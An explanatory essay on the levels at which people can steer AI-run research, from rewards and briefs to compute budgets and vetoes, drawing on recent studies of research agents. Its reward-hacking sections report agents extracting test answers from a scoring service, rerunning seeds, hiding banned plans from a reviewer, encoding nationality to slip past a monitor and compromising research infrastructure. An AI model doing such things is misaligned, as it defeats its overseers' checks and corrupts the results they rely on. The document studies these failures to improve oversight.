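# Levels at which humans can steer an AI-run research agenda

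## What is there to steer when AI runs a research agenda?

A research agenda is the set of questions an organisation is working on, their order of priority and the resources each receives. Until recently, people set the agenda and did nearly all the work under it. A research agent is an AI system that proposes, runs and interprets experiments over many steps with little human input. Research agents now do a growing share of the work, most visibly in AI research. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) calls this trend AI R&D automation in its *Technical primer* (2026).

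People can still steer AI-run research at control points, which are stages where a human decision can change what the agents do next. The five main control points are the reward or brief, the compute allocation, the project gate, the experiment review and the result veto. They differ a good deal in what a person can see and in how much work the agents have already done by the time the person decides.

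### One cycle of research

A research agent works in cycles. It proposes an idea, plans an experiment to test it, writes and runs the code, interprets the output and reports what it found. The next proposal builds on that report, so an agent that misreads one experiment will probably pursue the wrong idea next.

Fei, Li and colleagues (2026) documented a full run of this sort in materials science in *MatHarness*. They gave agents an open question about copper–zinc alloys: which of the two metals ends up at the surface when molecules from the surrounding gas stick to the alloy? Industry uses these alloys as a catalyst for making methanol. Several AI models debated candidate proposals, and the system screened the remaining ones for novelty, feasibility and scientific significance. It turned the winning proposal into a plan listing each calculation and what it depended on. Short trial runs caught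 bad settings before the computationally demanding simulations began. One agent then ran the simulations, a separate Auditor agent checked the work at set points, and a third agent wrote the paper.

The interpretation step mattered a lot. The agent first screened 171 configurations with an approximate, low-compute model, and the results suggested that most of the molecules made little difference to how much zinc reached the surface. In the full simulations, however, the molecules kept zinc away in 14 of 17 cases. The agent revised its hypothesis and from then on used the approximate model only to decide which calculations to run first.

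The run took about two weeks and roughly 970 hours of processor time, and it produced one manuscript. The agents revised their plan six times and made 13,679 tool calls (single actions, such as running a command or opening a file), while people intervened 16 times. This is a single run, so it doesn't show how much such runs vary.

### From cycles to an agenda

A project is a bounded piece of work on one question, made up of many experiments. The copper–zinc study was one project. A direction is a line of research containing many projects, such as one approach to training AI models. The agenda is the set of directions, with their priorities and resources. Decisions at higher levels affect more work. Changing one experiment's settings affects one result, while halving a direction's processor time affects every project in it, including projects that nobody has proposed yet.

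OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a September report on how the company's researchers use agents, divides AI research work into six phases:

- decide: what to work on, what to continue, where to allocate resources
- design: research ideas and engineering specifications
- build: code and datasets
- run: training and evaluation runs, hardware, and serving models to users
- analyse: experiments, models, deployment and outside work
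- communicate: findings, feedback, status and decisions

OpenAI took these phases from *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. O\*NET is a database that breaks about 1,000 American jobs into tasks. Epoch AI did the same for the work of a frontier AI company and listed more than sixty tasks. Each phase has its own inputs and outputs. The "run" phase, for example, might start with a benchmark and its supporting code and produce a set of final results. Within that phase, Epoch AI distinguishes between monitoring runs, keeping the hardware healthy, and keeping the service to users stable. It also rates every task from 0 (AI adds nothing) to 5 (AI does the task end to end with little or no human involvement). It calls the ratings quite subjective, and warns that future AI systems might make progress in ways that don't resemble human research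 at all, which a list built on human workflows would miss.

An agent's cycle covers the last five phases fairly neatly. Proposing and planning are design work, coding is building, and so on down to the report. "Decide" has no obvious place in the cycle, which makes Epoch AI's division useful here. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) uses a shorter list of stages, with coming up with ideas and prioritising them in a single stage. Epoch AI puts having ideas under design and choosing among them under decide, so one can describe a laboratory where agents produce most of the ideas and people still choose among them.

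### The five control points

People first steer the agenda through the reward or the brief. The reward is the score, grader or keep-or-discard rule that determines which of an agent's actions or results count as success. The brief is the written instructions that give agents their question, constraints and budget. In the copper–zinc run, people wrote one initial specification and later changed the goal twice.

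Compute allocation means dividing processor time among research directions. It can include floors (a minimum that a direction always gets), caps, and reserves that nobody may use without asking. The person deciding looks at a budget and perhaps some progress summaries, and need not read individual proposals.

At the project gate, a person approves, changes or refuses a project before it starts. In an AI-run agenda, an agent will usually have written the proposal that the person reviews. The agents therefore have some influence over the decision, because they determine which projects reach the gate and how those projects are described.

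Experiment review means checking one experiment's plan, code, logs or output. Four of the 16 interventions in the copper–zinc run were corrections at about this level, such as a correction to how the system used its hardware. Fei and colleagues turned each fix into a standing instruction for the agents and report that none of those faults recurred.

The last level is the result veto, a human decision not to accept, publish, build on or deploy a finished result. The agents have already used the compute by then, but the veto still steers later work. If people refuse to build on a result and the agents respect that refusal, the result cannot become the starting point of the next project.

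| Control point | What a person looks at | How often | Before or after the work | Place in the six phases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward or brief | A grader, a scoring rule or a set of instructions | At the start, then at each rewrite | Before | Decide and design; a grader also takes building |
| Compute allocation | A budget of processor time | At each planning round | Before the spending it covers | Decide |
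| Project gate | A proposal | Once per proposal | Before the experiments, after some planning | Between design and build |
| Experiment review | One experiment's plan, code, logs or output | Up to once per experiment | Before, during or after | Design through analyse |
| Result veto | A finished result and the evidence for it | Once per reported result | After | After communicate, feeding back into decide |

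Real decisions do not always fit one row. Nine of the 16 interventions in the copper–zinc run were approvals or escalations at decision points where the agents stopped and asked. One of these approved an extra set of validation calculations, which resembles a small project gate. Another redirected compute to a new series of simulations, which is compute allocation within a single project. The system's rules barred people from editing files or steering off the record, so that anyone reading the history later could tell human turns from agent turns.

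### Steering and quality control

Steering means choosing where research goes, while quality control means checking that it was done properly. Chan and colleagues include both in their definition of oversight, which is the extent to which a person understands the AI research process and exercises informed control over it to produce the outputs they want.

It helps to separate choosing research questions from carrying out projects because either can fail while the other works. Agents can execute a project flawlessly on a question nobody needed answered, and a bug can produce a wrong answer to a well-chosen question. The two also require different knowledge. Someone who can find an error in a simulation may have no view on whether the organisation should study catalysts.

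Some decisions in the copper–zinc run were clearly quality control, such as when the Auditor agent blocked a ranking of crystal surfaces because the underlying calculations had used inconsistent numerical grids. Others were clearly steering, such as when people changed the goal midway. The most instructive episode was a mixture, because a check on a comparison led to compute being spent on a question that had not been in the plan. The draft paper's central claim was that the geometry of the surface determines whether one molecule, formate, draws zinc to the surface or keeps it away. The Auditor found that the two surfaces being compared also differed in how densely formate covered them, and requested new simulations at matched densities. These overturned the claim by showing that, on one of the two surfaces, the direction of the effect depended on the density.

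Most control points mix steering and quality control. Compute allocation is nearly all steering. Experiment review is mostly quality control, though stopping an experiment also frees its resources for something else. At the project gate, a person has to ask whether the question is worth the money and whether the design could answer it. At the veto, they have to ask whether the result is true and whether anyone should build on it. A reward fully combines the two, since the same score sets the target and measures whether the agent hit it.

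Chan and colleagues suggest that as AI does more of the research, human work could shift towards verifying that experiments were designed and run correctly. If so, there could be so much to check that it takes up most of people's attention, and they could end up steering less without anyone having decided that they should.

### Who sets priorities in late 2026

OpenAI stated in September 2026 that people still set its priorities, pick the ideas and results worth following up, and decide when to scale up, pause or release a system. They had used the power to pause that summer, when OpenAI halted reinforcement learning (training by reward) on its latest models intended for deployment for two weeks after agents compromised its research infrastructure in July. AISI described the industry in much the same way in November, but its wording on priorities, ideas and results is so close to OpenAI's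 that it may not be independent evidence.

OpenAI also sorted the text its agents produced into the six phases, and found that high-level planning was a minimal fraction of it. This is weak evidence that agents do little of the planning, because plans are much shorter than code and would be a small fraction of the text even if agents did all the planning. How often researchers had to step in is more informative. Over the six months before the report, more than half of the agents' successes on tasks that would take a person four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention. A lot of present-day steering is evidently informal, with researchers correcting agents partway through tasks rather than at formal gates.

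Another developer's self-assessment supports this. *ZGCM-1* (2026), which describes an open AI model for mathematics and search, reports the autonomy level that the model's developers agreed on for each of eleven kinds of research and engineering task. Experimentation and monitoring got level 4, as did deployment engineering. At that level, AI plans, executes and iterates within objectives that people have set. The design of model architectures and of learning algorithms got only level 2, at which AI carries out workflows that people have specified. The other seven tasks got level 3, at which consequential decisions need human approval. OpenAI has had a similar experience with monitoring. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents did well at checking training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the running of finished models.

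The human role is changing, and faster in generating ideas than in setting priorities. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) summarises interviews from a second OpenAI report, published in November. The researchers interviewed criticised their agents' research judgment and credited people with the sampled ideas behind GPT-6 Astra. For its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, however, they said that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had helped generate key insights about pretraining, the long first stage of training. One researcher had "no confidence" that the human edge in ideas would last. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, estimated that the share of its AI research and development led by Claude rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. "Led" here means that Claude completed most of a task from a broad prompt under human supervision, and the estimate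 relies partly on Claude's own ratings. A person still wrote the prompt, but a broad prompt leaves many choices open, so someone who delegates a quarter of the work this way steers it mainly by writing the prompt and deciding what to accept at the end.

### An invented programme

One example with fixed numbers makes it easier to compare the control points on equal terms. The following research programme and its figures are invented.

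An AI company runs a programme with four directions: training methods, training data, cheaper inference, and alignment (getting models to do what their developers intend). Agents write all the proposals, run all the experiments and draft all the reports, which is more than OpenAI describes its own agents doing. Each week they submit 40 project proposals, run 1,000 experiments and report 50 results. There can be more results than proposals because one project can report several results, and many of a week's results come from projects that began earlier. The people responsible for the programme have a combined 60 hours a week to oversee all five control points, from rewriting a brief to reading the logs of a suspicious run.

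## What can people steer by setting the reward or the brief?

Someone in the invented programme has to decide how the company scores its 1,000 experiments a week, which are too many for anyone to read. That decision shapes even the projects that nobody picked. An agent whose last idea raised its score tends to propose something similar next, and ideas that lower the score drop out of the search. After enough rounds, most of the work is on ideas that score well. If the company scored its cheaper-inference agents on speed alone, they would eventually find changes that made the models faster but worse, and would keep proposing more of them.

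A brief is written in natural language, so agents have to interpret it and weigh it against everything else they have seen, including their own recent scores. In the studies below, agents mostly followed the score when it conflicted with a suggestion.

### Four ways to express a preference

People can build their preferences into an AI-run agenda in several ways:

- Trained-in reward: developers score an agent's output during training and adjust the model so that high-scoring output becomes more likely.
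- Grader: the agent submits work during a run, gets a score back and reads it before proposing the next idea. The model itself doesn't change.
- Keep-or-discard rule: a change becomes the new starting point if it beats the best result so far, and otherwise the agent undoes it.
- Brief: people give written instructions, with no score attached to the wording.

In *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research*, Si, Yang and colleagues (2026) used the same kind of score as a grader and as a reward for training, and got quite different results. Their system turned a written idea into code, ran the experiment and returned the score. In the grader version, models read the scores of earlier ideas, then proposed variants of the good ones and some new ideas. Within ten rounds, this raised a small model's accuracy on maths problems from 48.0% to 69.4%, slightly above the 68.8% achieved by the best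 student solution in a Stanford course that set the same task.

When the researchers trained a model on the score, the average idea got better but the best idea did not. On a task about training a small language model faster, two simple changes made up 51 of the 128 ideas in the first batch and 119 of 128 by the end. Ideas that failed to run scored zero, so the safest way to earn reward was to propose something easy to code. The grader version used stronger models, so the comparison is loose. Still, people can replace a grader between runs, while a habit the model learned in training stays until someone trains it out.

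### Ten weeks in Dublin

*Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (Safdar and Saadeldin, 2026), from University College Dublin, is an unusually complete record of steering by rule and brief. One agent had sole charge of designing an image classifier. Most classifiers in this family compare different regions of a picture with each other, but this one could compare only channels, the separate feature maps that the network computes across the whole picture. This restriction made the problem unfamiliar enough that the agent couldn't fall back on well-known recipes.

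The agent worked on one hypothesis at a time. It read its research log, proposed a single change with a written motivation, edited the settings or the code, and submitted a training job. If accuracy beat the current champion, the change became part of the new champion. If not, the agent reverted it. Over about ten weeks the agent tested roughly 100 hypotheses and used about 2,400 GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one graphics processor running for an hour). The researchers recorded every intervention they made:

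| Point in the run | What the researchers did |
|---|---|
| Start | Issued the brief and the working procedure |
| During the first stage | Told the agent to end its turn after submitting a job |
| Start of the second stage | Opened up the research literature, permitted code changes, and required each hypothesis to cite prior work or declare itself an extrapolation |
| Start of the third stage | Moved to a bigger model and a harder dataset, and told the agent to retune its training settings |
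| During the third stage | Pointed out a plateau and put structural changes ahead of tuning |
| During the third stage | Required a full reading of the log each session and introduced a summary document |
| Start of the fourth stage | Required bold structural hypotheses and a novelty self-check, and offered a menu of five example directions |
| Start of the fourth stage | Switched the benchmark to ImageNet, a much larger image collection |
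| End | Stopped the run |

Most of these interventions changed the brief, and none involved picking a hypothesis, writing code or interpreting a result. The researchers also spent one to two hours a day watching for breakdowns.

#### What the keep-or-discard rule did

A rule to test one change at a time and keep it only if it helps is a form of hill-climbing. It prevents the agent from returning to a design it abandoned or combining two changes that fail separately but would work together. An agent that follows the rule will therefore look cautious whatever its own inclinations.

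The first hypothesis produced 21.4 of the 26.9 percentage points the agent eventually gained on CIFAR-10, a small image collection. Only six of the last 29 hypotheses in the first stage succeeded, adding an average of 0.17 points each. Late in the run, the agent found a small improvement by simplifying how the network compared channels, then proposed five variations on it in a row, all of which failed. During this stretch its notes included the line "pivot to a fundamentally different operator family", but the next proposal was another variation.

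Safdar and Saadeldin attribute most of this caution to the rule and some to the agent, which retreated to safe proposals after a bold one failed, even when the procedure allowed another attempt. Their reasoning is plausible, but they didn't run the same problem under a different rule, so the split between the two causes is a judgement.

The rule also led the agent to keep applying findings from one stage in the next. On CIFAR-10, turning off a technique that blends training images together raised accuracy by 0.68 points, so the agent kept it off. It carried the old training settings into the new stage and rechecked them after the researchers told it to retune. On the harder dataset, turning a mild version of the technique back on raised accuracy by 0.77 points.

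#### What the brief did

In the first stage, 2 of 42 hypotheses (5%) changed the network's code and the rest only changed settings. After people gave the agent access to the literature and permission to edit code, 16 of 21 hypotheses (76%) changed the code. The underlying agent was the same, so people had changed the kind of research it did without editing any of its hypotheses.

However, the researchers made several changes at that boundary. They gave the agent literature tools and permission to edit code, and they added a request for grounding in prior work to the brief. Any of these might account for most of the effect, and the data aren't enough to tell which. The average gain per idea didn't rise either. The success rate went from 36% to 38%, but the average gain per success, excluding the huge first gain, fell from 0.29 to 0.19 points.

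The brief had less effect when it only listed options. The original document named several directions that the agent never took up on its own, including sparse attention (where each channel attends to only a few others), linear-attention and state-space methods, and learning from a larger "teacher" model. Although the agent had read the list, it kept working close to its most recent success, a habit that Safdar and Saadeldin call success-chasing.

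The agent responded very differently to the menu at the start of the fourth stage, adapting all five items. These included sparse attention and the linear and state-space methods that it had previously passed over. Its first hypothesis of the stage was sparse attention. This time the brief also required the agent to propose bold structural hypotheses and assess the novelty of each proposal.

So a requirement seems to change what an agent does even when a suggestion doesn't, though the new benchmark was introduced at the same time and may have helped. The change didn't guarantee results. Only two hypotheses in the fourth stage succeeded, and together they raised accuracy from 77.65% to 77.91%. A linear-attention block, one of the directions on the menu, scored almost 15 points below the champion.

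This evidence comes from one agent working on one problem, with no repeat runs and no human researcher working under the same budget for comparison. Another run with identical instructions might have taken a different path, and the size of each effect could easily be peculiar to this run. The structural point about the rule still holds, because it follows from what the rule permits.

### When the reward is a benchmark

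In Dublin, a fairly sound score (accuracy on held-out images) led to a narrow search. Two studies from Anthropic's research fellowship programme show what can happen when many agents try to improve results on a benchmark, a standard test with a numerical score.

#### The first automated alignment researchers

Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, gave nine Claude agents the open problem of training a strong model when the only supervision comes from a weaker one. The reward was the "performance gap recovered", which is 0 if the strong model does no better than its weak teacher and 1 if it does as well as it would have with correct labels. Two of the researchers had spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 after five more days and a total of 800 agent-hours. Anthropic puts the cost at about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour.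 In April, the newsletter Import AI (2026) described the study as an early sign that automating AI research is possible, with many caveats.

Reward hacking is one of those caveats. It means scoring well on the reward without achieving what its author intended, and the agents found four ways to do it:

- On maths problems, they noticed that the most common answer was often correct. On coding problems, they worked out which model had probably written each solution and which models tended to be right. Neither trick uses the weak teacher at all.
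- They trained with many random seeds (the arbitrary starting numbers in a training run), kept whichever got the best test score, and built the next round on it.
- They extracted test answers from the scoring service. An agent would change its answer to one question, leave the others alone, resubmit and see whether the score rose. It did this for the five questions it was least sure about.
- They ran the coding solutions to find out which ones worked, when the task was to judge them from the weak teacher's labels.

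None of the researchers had predicted these hacks. When they patched the environment, the agents found new ones. A limit on submissions helped only when it was set at around ten across hundreds of hours of work, because the agents rationed their submissions under a looser limit.

The 0.97 comes from the chat-preference task, which the researchers chose for its resistance to hacking, and the winning method also worked on the maths and coding tasks. A second method worked on maths but failed on code. The researchers then tried one of the better methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system, and it gained half a point, within the noise. They suspect they had applied it badly. Even so, a near-perfect score on the small problem was poor evidence of value on the problem the company would care about.

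#### A broader reward

A follow-up, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, by Chen, Wen and Kirchner, used a reward that was harder to hack. The agents worked on small open models and had to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception, sycophancy (agreeing with users who are wrong) and giving in to jailbreaks (prompts that disguise a harmful request). Five agents worked in parallel on each behaviour for up to 48 hours, and each method had about 30 minutes of training on one processor.

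The reward combined three to five benchmarks per failure. For each one, the researchers calculated the share of possible improvement that a method achieved:

share closed = (new score − original score) / (1 − original score)

A model that went from 0.6 to 0.8 would have closed half the gap to 1.0. The researchers then took the geometric mean across benchmarks, which multiplies the n shares and takes the nth root. Suppose one method closes 90%, 90% and 0% of the gap on three benchmarks, and another closes 30% on each. The first method has an ordinary average of 60% but a geometric mean of 0%, while the second gets 30% on both measures. An agent therefore can't score well by fixing one benchmark and ignoring another.

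The agents submitted trained models and never saw the test questions, so they could not use the answer-extraction trick. A separate monitor read their code before training. The researchers also hid one benchmark per failure from the agents. For all ten failures, the top method on the leaderboard beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark. Selected methods also did better in almost all of the simulated conversations in which another AI model tried to provoke the bad behaviour, and they kept their gains on models up to 4.7 times larger.

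Whether gains carried over to other benchmarks appears to have depended heavily on the breadth of the reward. When Chen and colleagues scored one team on a single prompt-injection benchmark (which tests whether a model obeys instructions hidden in the data it is processing), the team's best method closed 70.9% of the gap on that benchmark. On two related benchmarks, it widened the gap by 11.9% and closed 2.0% of it, respectively. Almost none of the gains carried over for three teams working on jailbreaks that were also scored on single benchmarks.

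Cheating was much rarer than the earlier study might suggest, or the researchers caught less of it. They confirmed it in 39 of 1,601 methods, and none of the 39 became a reported result. In 26 cases, the agent only reran the same model, hoping for a better score by chance. In others, it copied a benchmark's format into the training data or disguised a banned plan so the reviewer wouldn't recognize it. The researchers caution that these agents weren't trying very hard to avoid detection.

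#### Did human ideas help?

Chen and colleagues also recruited 28 researchers, each with at least a year's experience in AI safety and a paper on one of the failures. These researchers had up to eight hours per idea and produced 30 ideas covering seven failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven. The comparison favors the agents, because the humans couldn't test and revise their ideas, and the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 noisy scores.

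In a comparison more relevant to steering, thirty runs started from one of the human ideas, with instructions to implement it faithfully, build on it, and abandon it only after a fair try. Thirty others chose their own direction, and the two groups performed about equally well. In a further test on jailbreaks, giving five agents five different human ideas made the search more varied at first, but the extra variety disappeared within about 20 methods. All the teams then settled into much the same family of methods, apparently because the shared score had more influence than the different instructions.

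An earlier study by Wen and colleagues seems to show the opposite. Giving each of their nine agents a different, vague direction produced faster progress and a higher final score than giving them none. In development tests, detailed ideas written in advance did much worse than vague directions. The two studies used different problems and different versions of Claude, and the earlier one compared only one team of each kind, so I wouldn't put much weight on the disagreement. Vague directions may help by getting parallel agents to explore different ideas, and the content of a particular human idea may add little once agents can test hundreds of their own.

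An enforced instruction did have a clear effect. In two extra runs, Chen and colleagues refused to train any method that an AI judge considered too predictable. The judge's novelty scores for the winning methods rose from 39 to 64 for sycophancy and from 42 to 66 for power seeking. In the simulated conversations, the novel method was much safer than the ordinary one on power seeking but worse on sycophancy. As in Dublin, people could direct the search toward something new but couldn't ensure that it would be better.

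### Why more search widens the gap

Picking the result with the highest reward from many candidates favours good results, but also results whose reward happens to be too high. For example, if reward and true value both follow a standard normal distribution (average 0, standard deviation 1) and have a correlation of 0.6, a candidate with reward r has an expected true value of 0.6 × r.

The best of 10 candidates will have an average reward of 1.54, and so an expected value of 0.92. The best of 1,000 will have an average reward of 3.24 and an expected value of 1.94. The larger search roughly doubles the expected value, but it also roughly doubles the amount by which the reward overstates that value, from 0.62 to 1.30. In this case, people should keep searching but not treat the best candidate's reward as its real value.

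Chen and colleagues found a hint of this pattern in the follow-up study. They took methods from different points on two leaderboards and tested them in simulated conversations, where a lower score is safer. On deception, the score fell from 8.1 near the bottom of the leaderboard to 5.4 in the middle, but the winner scored 5.7. On prompt injection, it fell from 7.8 to 2.5, and the winner scored 2.1. With only four methods per leaderboard, the researchers can't tell whether the benefit levels off or keeps growing slowly.

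The calculation assumes well-behaved errors. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) treats reward as true value plus an error, and derives the expected true value of candidates whose reward exceeds a very high threshold. When the error is independent of value, the result depends on how common extreme errors are. If they are vanishingly rare (a "light-tailed" error), expected value keeps rising with the threshold, provided value has no upper limit. If they are much more common (a "heavy-tailed" error) and the error's tail is sufficiently heavier than that of value, expected value falls back to the average of the whole pool, so selecting on reward achieves nothing.

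A candidate can get an extremely high score because it is excellent or because the score contains a huge error. When errors are heavy-tailed, the second explanation is far more likely.

A simplified research example gives the same result. It uses the numbers above, except that one candidate in 1,000 has a bug that is unrelated to the candidate's value and raises its score above that of every candidate without the bug.

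| Candidates | Expected value of the top scorer, no bugs | Chance that at least one has the bug | Expected value of the top scorer, with bugs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.92 | 1% | 0.91 |
| 100 | 1.50 | 10% | 1.36 |
| 1,000 | 1.94 | 63% | 0.72 |

Here a search over 1,000 candidates does worse than a search over 10, and with 10,000 the top score would almost certainly come from a bug. Finding and removing the bugs before choosing a winner would restore the results in the first column, so the code monitor in the follow-up study matters more as the number of methods grows.

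It's unclear how often real research scores behave this way. Kwa and colleagues tested two reward models (models trained to predict human ratings), and the scores looked light-tailed. They also think that error and value are probably not independent in practice, so the reassuring half of their result may not apply either. A reward with a maximum, such as accuracy, rules out infinitely large errors, but an exploit that reaches the maximum, such as extracting enough test answers, would still outrank all the honest work.

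### Rewarding merit before the result is in

All the rewards so far depend on outcomes, which gives an agent a reason to influence how people measure the outcome. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) proposes removing that reason during training. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an action gets credit for the rewards that come after it. MONA gives each step credit only for its immediate reward and for an overseer's judgement of how useful the step will be later. The overseer judges this without seeing what actually happens.

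The researchers tested MONA in three simple settings. In one, a model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. With ordinary training, it learned to write correct but very easy tests, then code that passed them without solving the problem. With MONA, it earned less reward but did better on a separate set of proper tests. In another setting, a model had to rewrite a loan application without the applicant's nationality and then decide on the loan based on the rewrite. With ordinary training, it learned to signal nationality through the tone of the rewrite, which a monitor looking for mentions of nationality didn't catch. The MONA model didn't learn to do this. In the third, a small grid world, the ordinary agent learned to block a camera so that it could score twice.

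A research agent might do something similar by choosing a weak baseline early in a project so that its method looks impressive at the end. Under MONA, the agent would get credit for the baseline only if the overseer thought it was a sensible choice at the time.

The drawback is that the agent won't learn good strategies that the overseer can't recognise in advance. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of Move 37, played by the Go program AlphaGo against the champion Lee Sedol, which top players first took for a blunder. The loss could also be large in research. Wen and colleagues report that their agents succeeded in many directions that the researchers had expected to fail. An approval reward based on those expectations would have discouraged that work. How much a laboratory would lose, and how useful a project gate is, both depend on how well people can forecast which ideas will work.

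MONA also does nothing to prevent single-step hacks, such as writing code that just returns the expected test answers. It stops working if the approval comes to depend on outcomes. When the researchers based approval on what a frozen copy of the model would decide next, the agent learned to pass nationality to the copy. They advised against using MONA on the systems of early 2025, for which they thought better monitoring was enough. They didn't test it on research agents.

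### What this level catches and misses

Setting the reward or the brief is the best way to correct a wrong overall aim, because one change affects every later project. Chen and colleagues knew that a model can look safer by refusing more requests, including harmless ones. In a larger experiment on ten kinds of failure at once, they therefore disqualified any method that made a 32-billion-parameter model refuse harmless requests more often. The best method that passed scored 21.61, while the best disqualified one scored 48.02. Without that rule, the agents would have spent a week making the model less helpful, and a method that did so would have topped the leaderboard.

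The rule worked because somebody had thought of the problem beforehand. Agents can trade away anything that the scoring leaves out or measures only loosely. In the main study, every method had to pass a check that it hadn't damaged the model's general abilities. All ten winning methods passed, yet measured instruction-following fell on all ten, by 9.5 to 12 points in five cases. The test was too small to distinguish drops of that size from noise, so the check could catch only much larger ones. Wen and colleagues mention that their reward also left out qualities that matter in production, such as whether a method uses hardware efficiently or fits a company's existing systems.

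Steering at this level is also a poor way to deal with a single bad project. The Dublin agent's linear-attention experiment failed badly and the rule rejected it, but only after the training run had used its compute. The rule can also accept a bad idea that gets a lucky score. It accepted several changes that improved accuracy by 0.01 points, and Safdar and Saadeldin had no budget to repeat every accepted experiment with different seeds. Some of those gains were probably noise, and every later hypothesis built on them.

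## What can people steer by dividing up the compute?

Even if each of the invented programme's four directions had an excellent reward, the company could still do almost no alignment research if it gave alignment too little compute. Rewards determine what agents aim for, and the compute allocation determines how many attempts they get. A person can change the allocation in minutes, but compute allocated to alignment supports bad alignment research as well as good.

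### Five instruments

Suppose the programme has 10,000 GPU-hours a week, or ten for each of its 1,000 experiments. The people in charge can combine five instruments to divide them up:

| Instrument | Example | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed share | Training data gets 2,500 GPU-hours every week | Keeps priorities stable when another direction has a good month |
| Floor | Alignment gets at least 1,500, whatever its recent results | Protects work whose progress is slow or hard to measure |
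| Cap | Cheaper inference gets at most 4,000 | Leaves room for the other directions |
| Reserve | People hold back 1,000 for ideas that look unpromising | Pays for work that a scoring rule would pass over |
| Staged release | A project gets 50 at first, and 500 more if the early results hold up | Limits the loss from a bad project |

How well a cap on compute works depends on how well it is enforced. In *RSIGym* (2026), a test environment for agents that try to improve AI models, each service checks the agent's remaining budget before starting a job and records how much the job used afterwards. When the budget runs out, the system stops even a training run already under way. This prevents runaway use of a resource, provided that the budget covers that resource. A cap on tokens (the chunks of text a model reads and writes), for example, doesn't limit the processor time an agent uses for its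 experiments.

Staged release favours projects that look good early. In the copper–zinc study, a rule that released compute based on the misleading first screening might have ended the project. *AlphaLab* (2026), a system of several research agents, instead narrows its search as it runs out of experiments. Its planning agent is instructed to explore freely while more than 20 experiments remain, then to keep to promising directions, and, once fewer than five remain, to propose only experiments with strong evidence that they will beat the current best. An idea that the agent has late therefore needs much stronger evidence than it would have needed at the start.

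*A Society of Researchers* (Asaria, Gandhi and Salomone, 2026) describes a working system that people steer mainly through budgets. The deployment, Research City, has involved about ten thousand agents in total. One person, the "mayor", issues calls for proposals instead of assigning tasks, and each call sets aside a budget from a shared pool. Lead agents decide whether to apply, three AI judges score the applications, and the best ones get grants. Unspent compute goes back to the pool.

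If the judges can see an applicant's reputation, early winners may keep winning whatever the merit of their later ideas. Asaria and colleagues therefore pair visible reputations with a lottery among the proposals near the funding line, which hands out something like a reserve. They haven't yet established how wide the band around that line should be.

### Letting results set the shares

People could also let measured success decide who gets the compute. Yu, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *PrimeScientist*, built a rule of this kind for dividing an agent's effort among competing research plans. The system groups related plans into branches, and a branch's value Q is the average reward of the plans tried in it. The chance of picking a branch that the agent has already tried is proportional to Q^α, where

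α = 1 / (fraction of the budget left), up to a maximum of 10.

Early on, α is close to 1 and the agent spreads its effort widely. As the budget shrinks, α grows and the agent concentrates on whatever has scored best.

Yu and colleagues designed the rule for a single task, but applying it to the invented programme shows what happens when shares follow scores. Suppose cheaper inference scores 0.8, training methods and training data score 0.6 each, and alignment scores 0.4. Out of every 1,000 experiments, the directions would get roughly:

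| Budget left | α | Cheaper inference | Training methods | Training data | Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1 | 333 | 250 | 250 | 167 |
| Half | 2 | 421 | 237 | 237 | 105 |
| A tenth | 10 | 898 | 51 | 51 | 1 |

Alignment gets one experiment in 1,000 because of the four scores and the assumption that 0.4 in alignment and 0.8 in cheaper inference are points on the same scale. Nobody chose that figure directly, but whoever wrote the graders has in effect set the allocation, possibly without realising it. If agents learn to exploit a flaw in a grader, the results in that direction are inflated, and the direction then receives more compute to produce more of them. A 15% floor would have kept alignment at 150 experiments.

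The rule seems to help within a single task where everyone accepts the score. Yu and colleagues compared their whole system with a simple keep-or-discard loop on 12 tasks that involved rediscovering published AI findings. Their system earned an average reward 10.3% higher with about half as many attempts. On eight tasks where they changed only the selection rule, theirs averaged 0.598, against 0.563 for always taking the best-scoring branch and 0.546 for choosing at random. That advantage is modest and based on one search per task, and random choice scored highest on two of the eight. All of these comparisons take the task as given, so they can't show whether the method would choose well between inference and alignment.

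Giving a successful direction more compute may also achieve little if its agents are stuck. In *Fork-and-Flush*, Papailiopoulos (2026) found that separate runs of the same agent on the same task often levelled off at quite different scores, and that considerable extra compute didn't close the gap. Papailiopoulos then tried periodically splitting a run into parallel copies, each with the accumulated files but a fresh conversation, and continuing from whichever copy scored highest. Across 13 tasks and at equal compute, this improved the average normalised score by 66.0% over a single long run and by 44.4% over the best of several independent runs. A manager who sets only a direction's total compute leaves the agents to decide whether to split runs this way.

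In Research City, compute goes to proposals before anyone knows the results, so a lab doesn't lose its grant by reporting a negative result. The agenda still narrowed. The mayor's first call for proposals asked for better pretraining and named no technique. The labs converged on "growth", which means building a model from a smaller trained one, and the mayor wrote each later call in response to their papers. One lab eventually reported that growth reached the same quality with about 30% less compute, though other labs that tested the underlying claim didn't all agree. Growth may well have deserved the attention, but a person who takes each new priority from the agents' latest papers follows the agents' judgement about as closely as a formula would. The mayor later opened a call with no set direction, and it brought in topics unrelated to growth.

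### Crowding

Agents working separately can still choose the same project. They often share a model, a brief and a reading list, so the idea that looks best to one tends to look best to the others.

In *Many agents, few projects*, Averroes Labs, a group that studies autonomous researchers, asked 120 frontier AI agents to each choose an AI safety project, then to choose again using a weighted random draw. Fantl (2026) reports in *Dear autonomous researcher* that without the draw, the agents were as crowded as if they had split evenly over about 60 projects. With the draw, they were as crowded as if they had split evenly over about 890.

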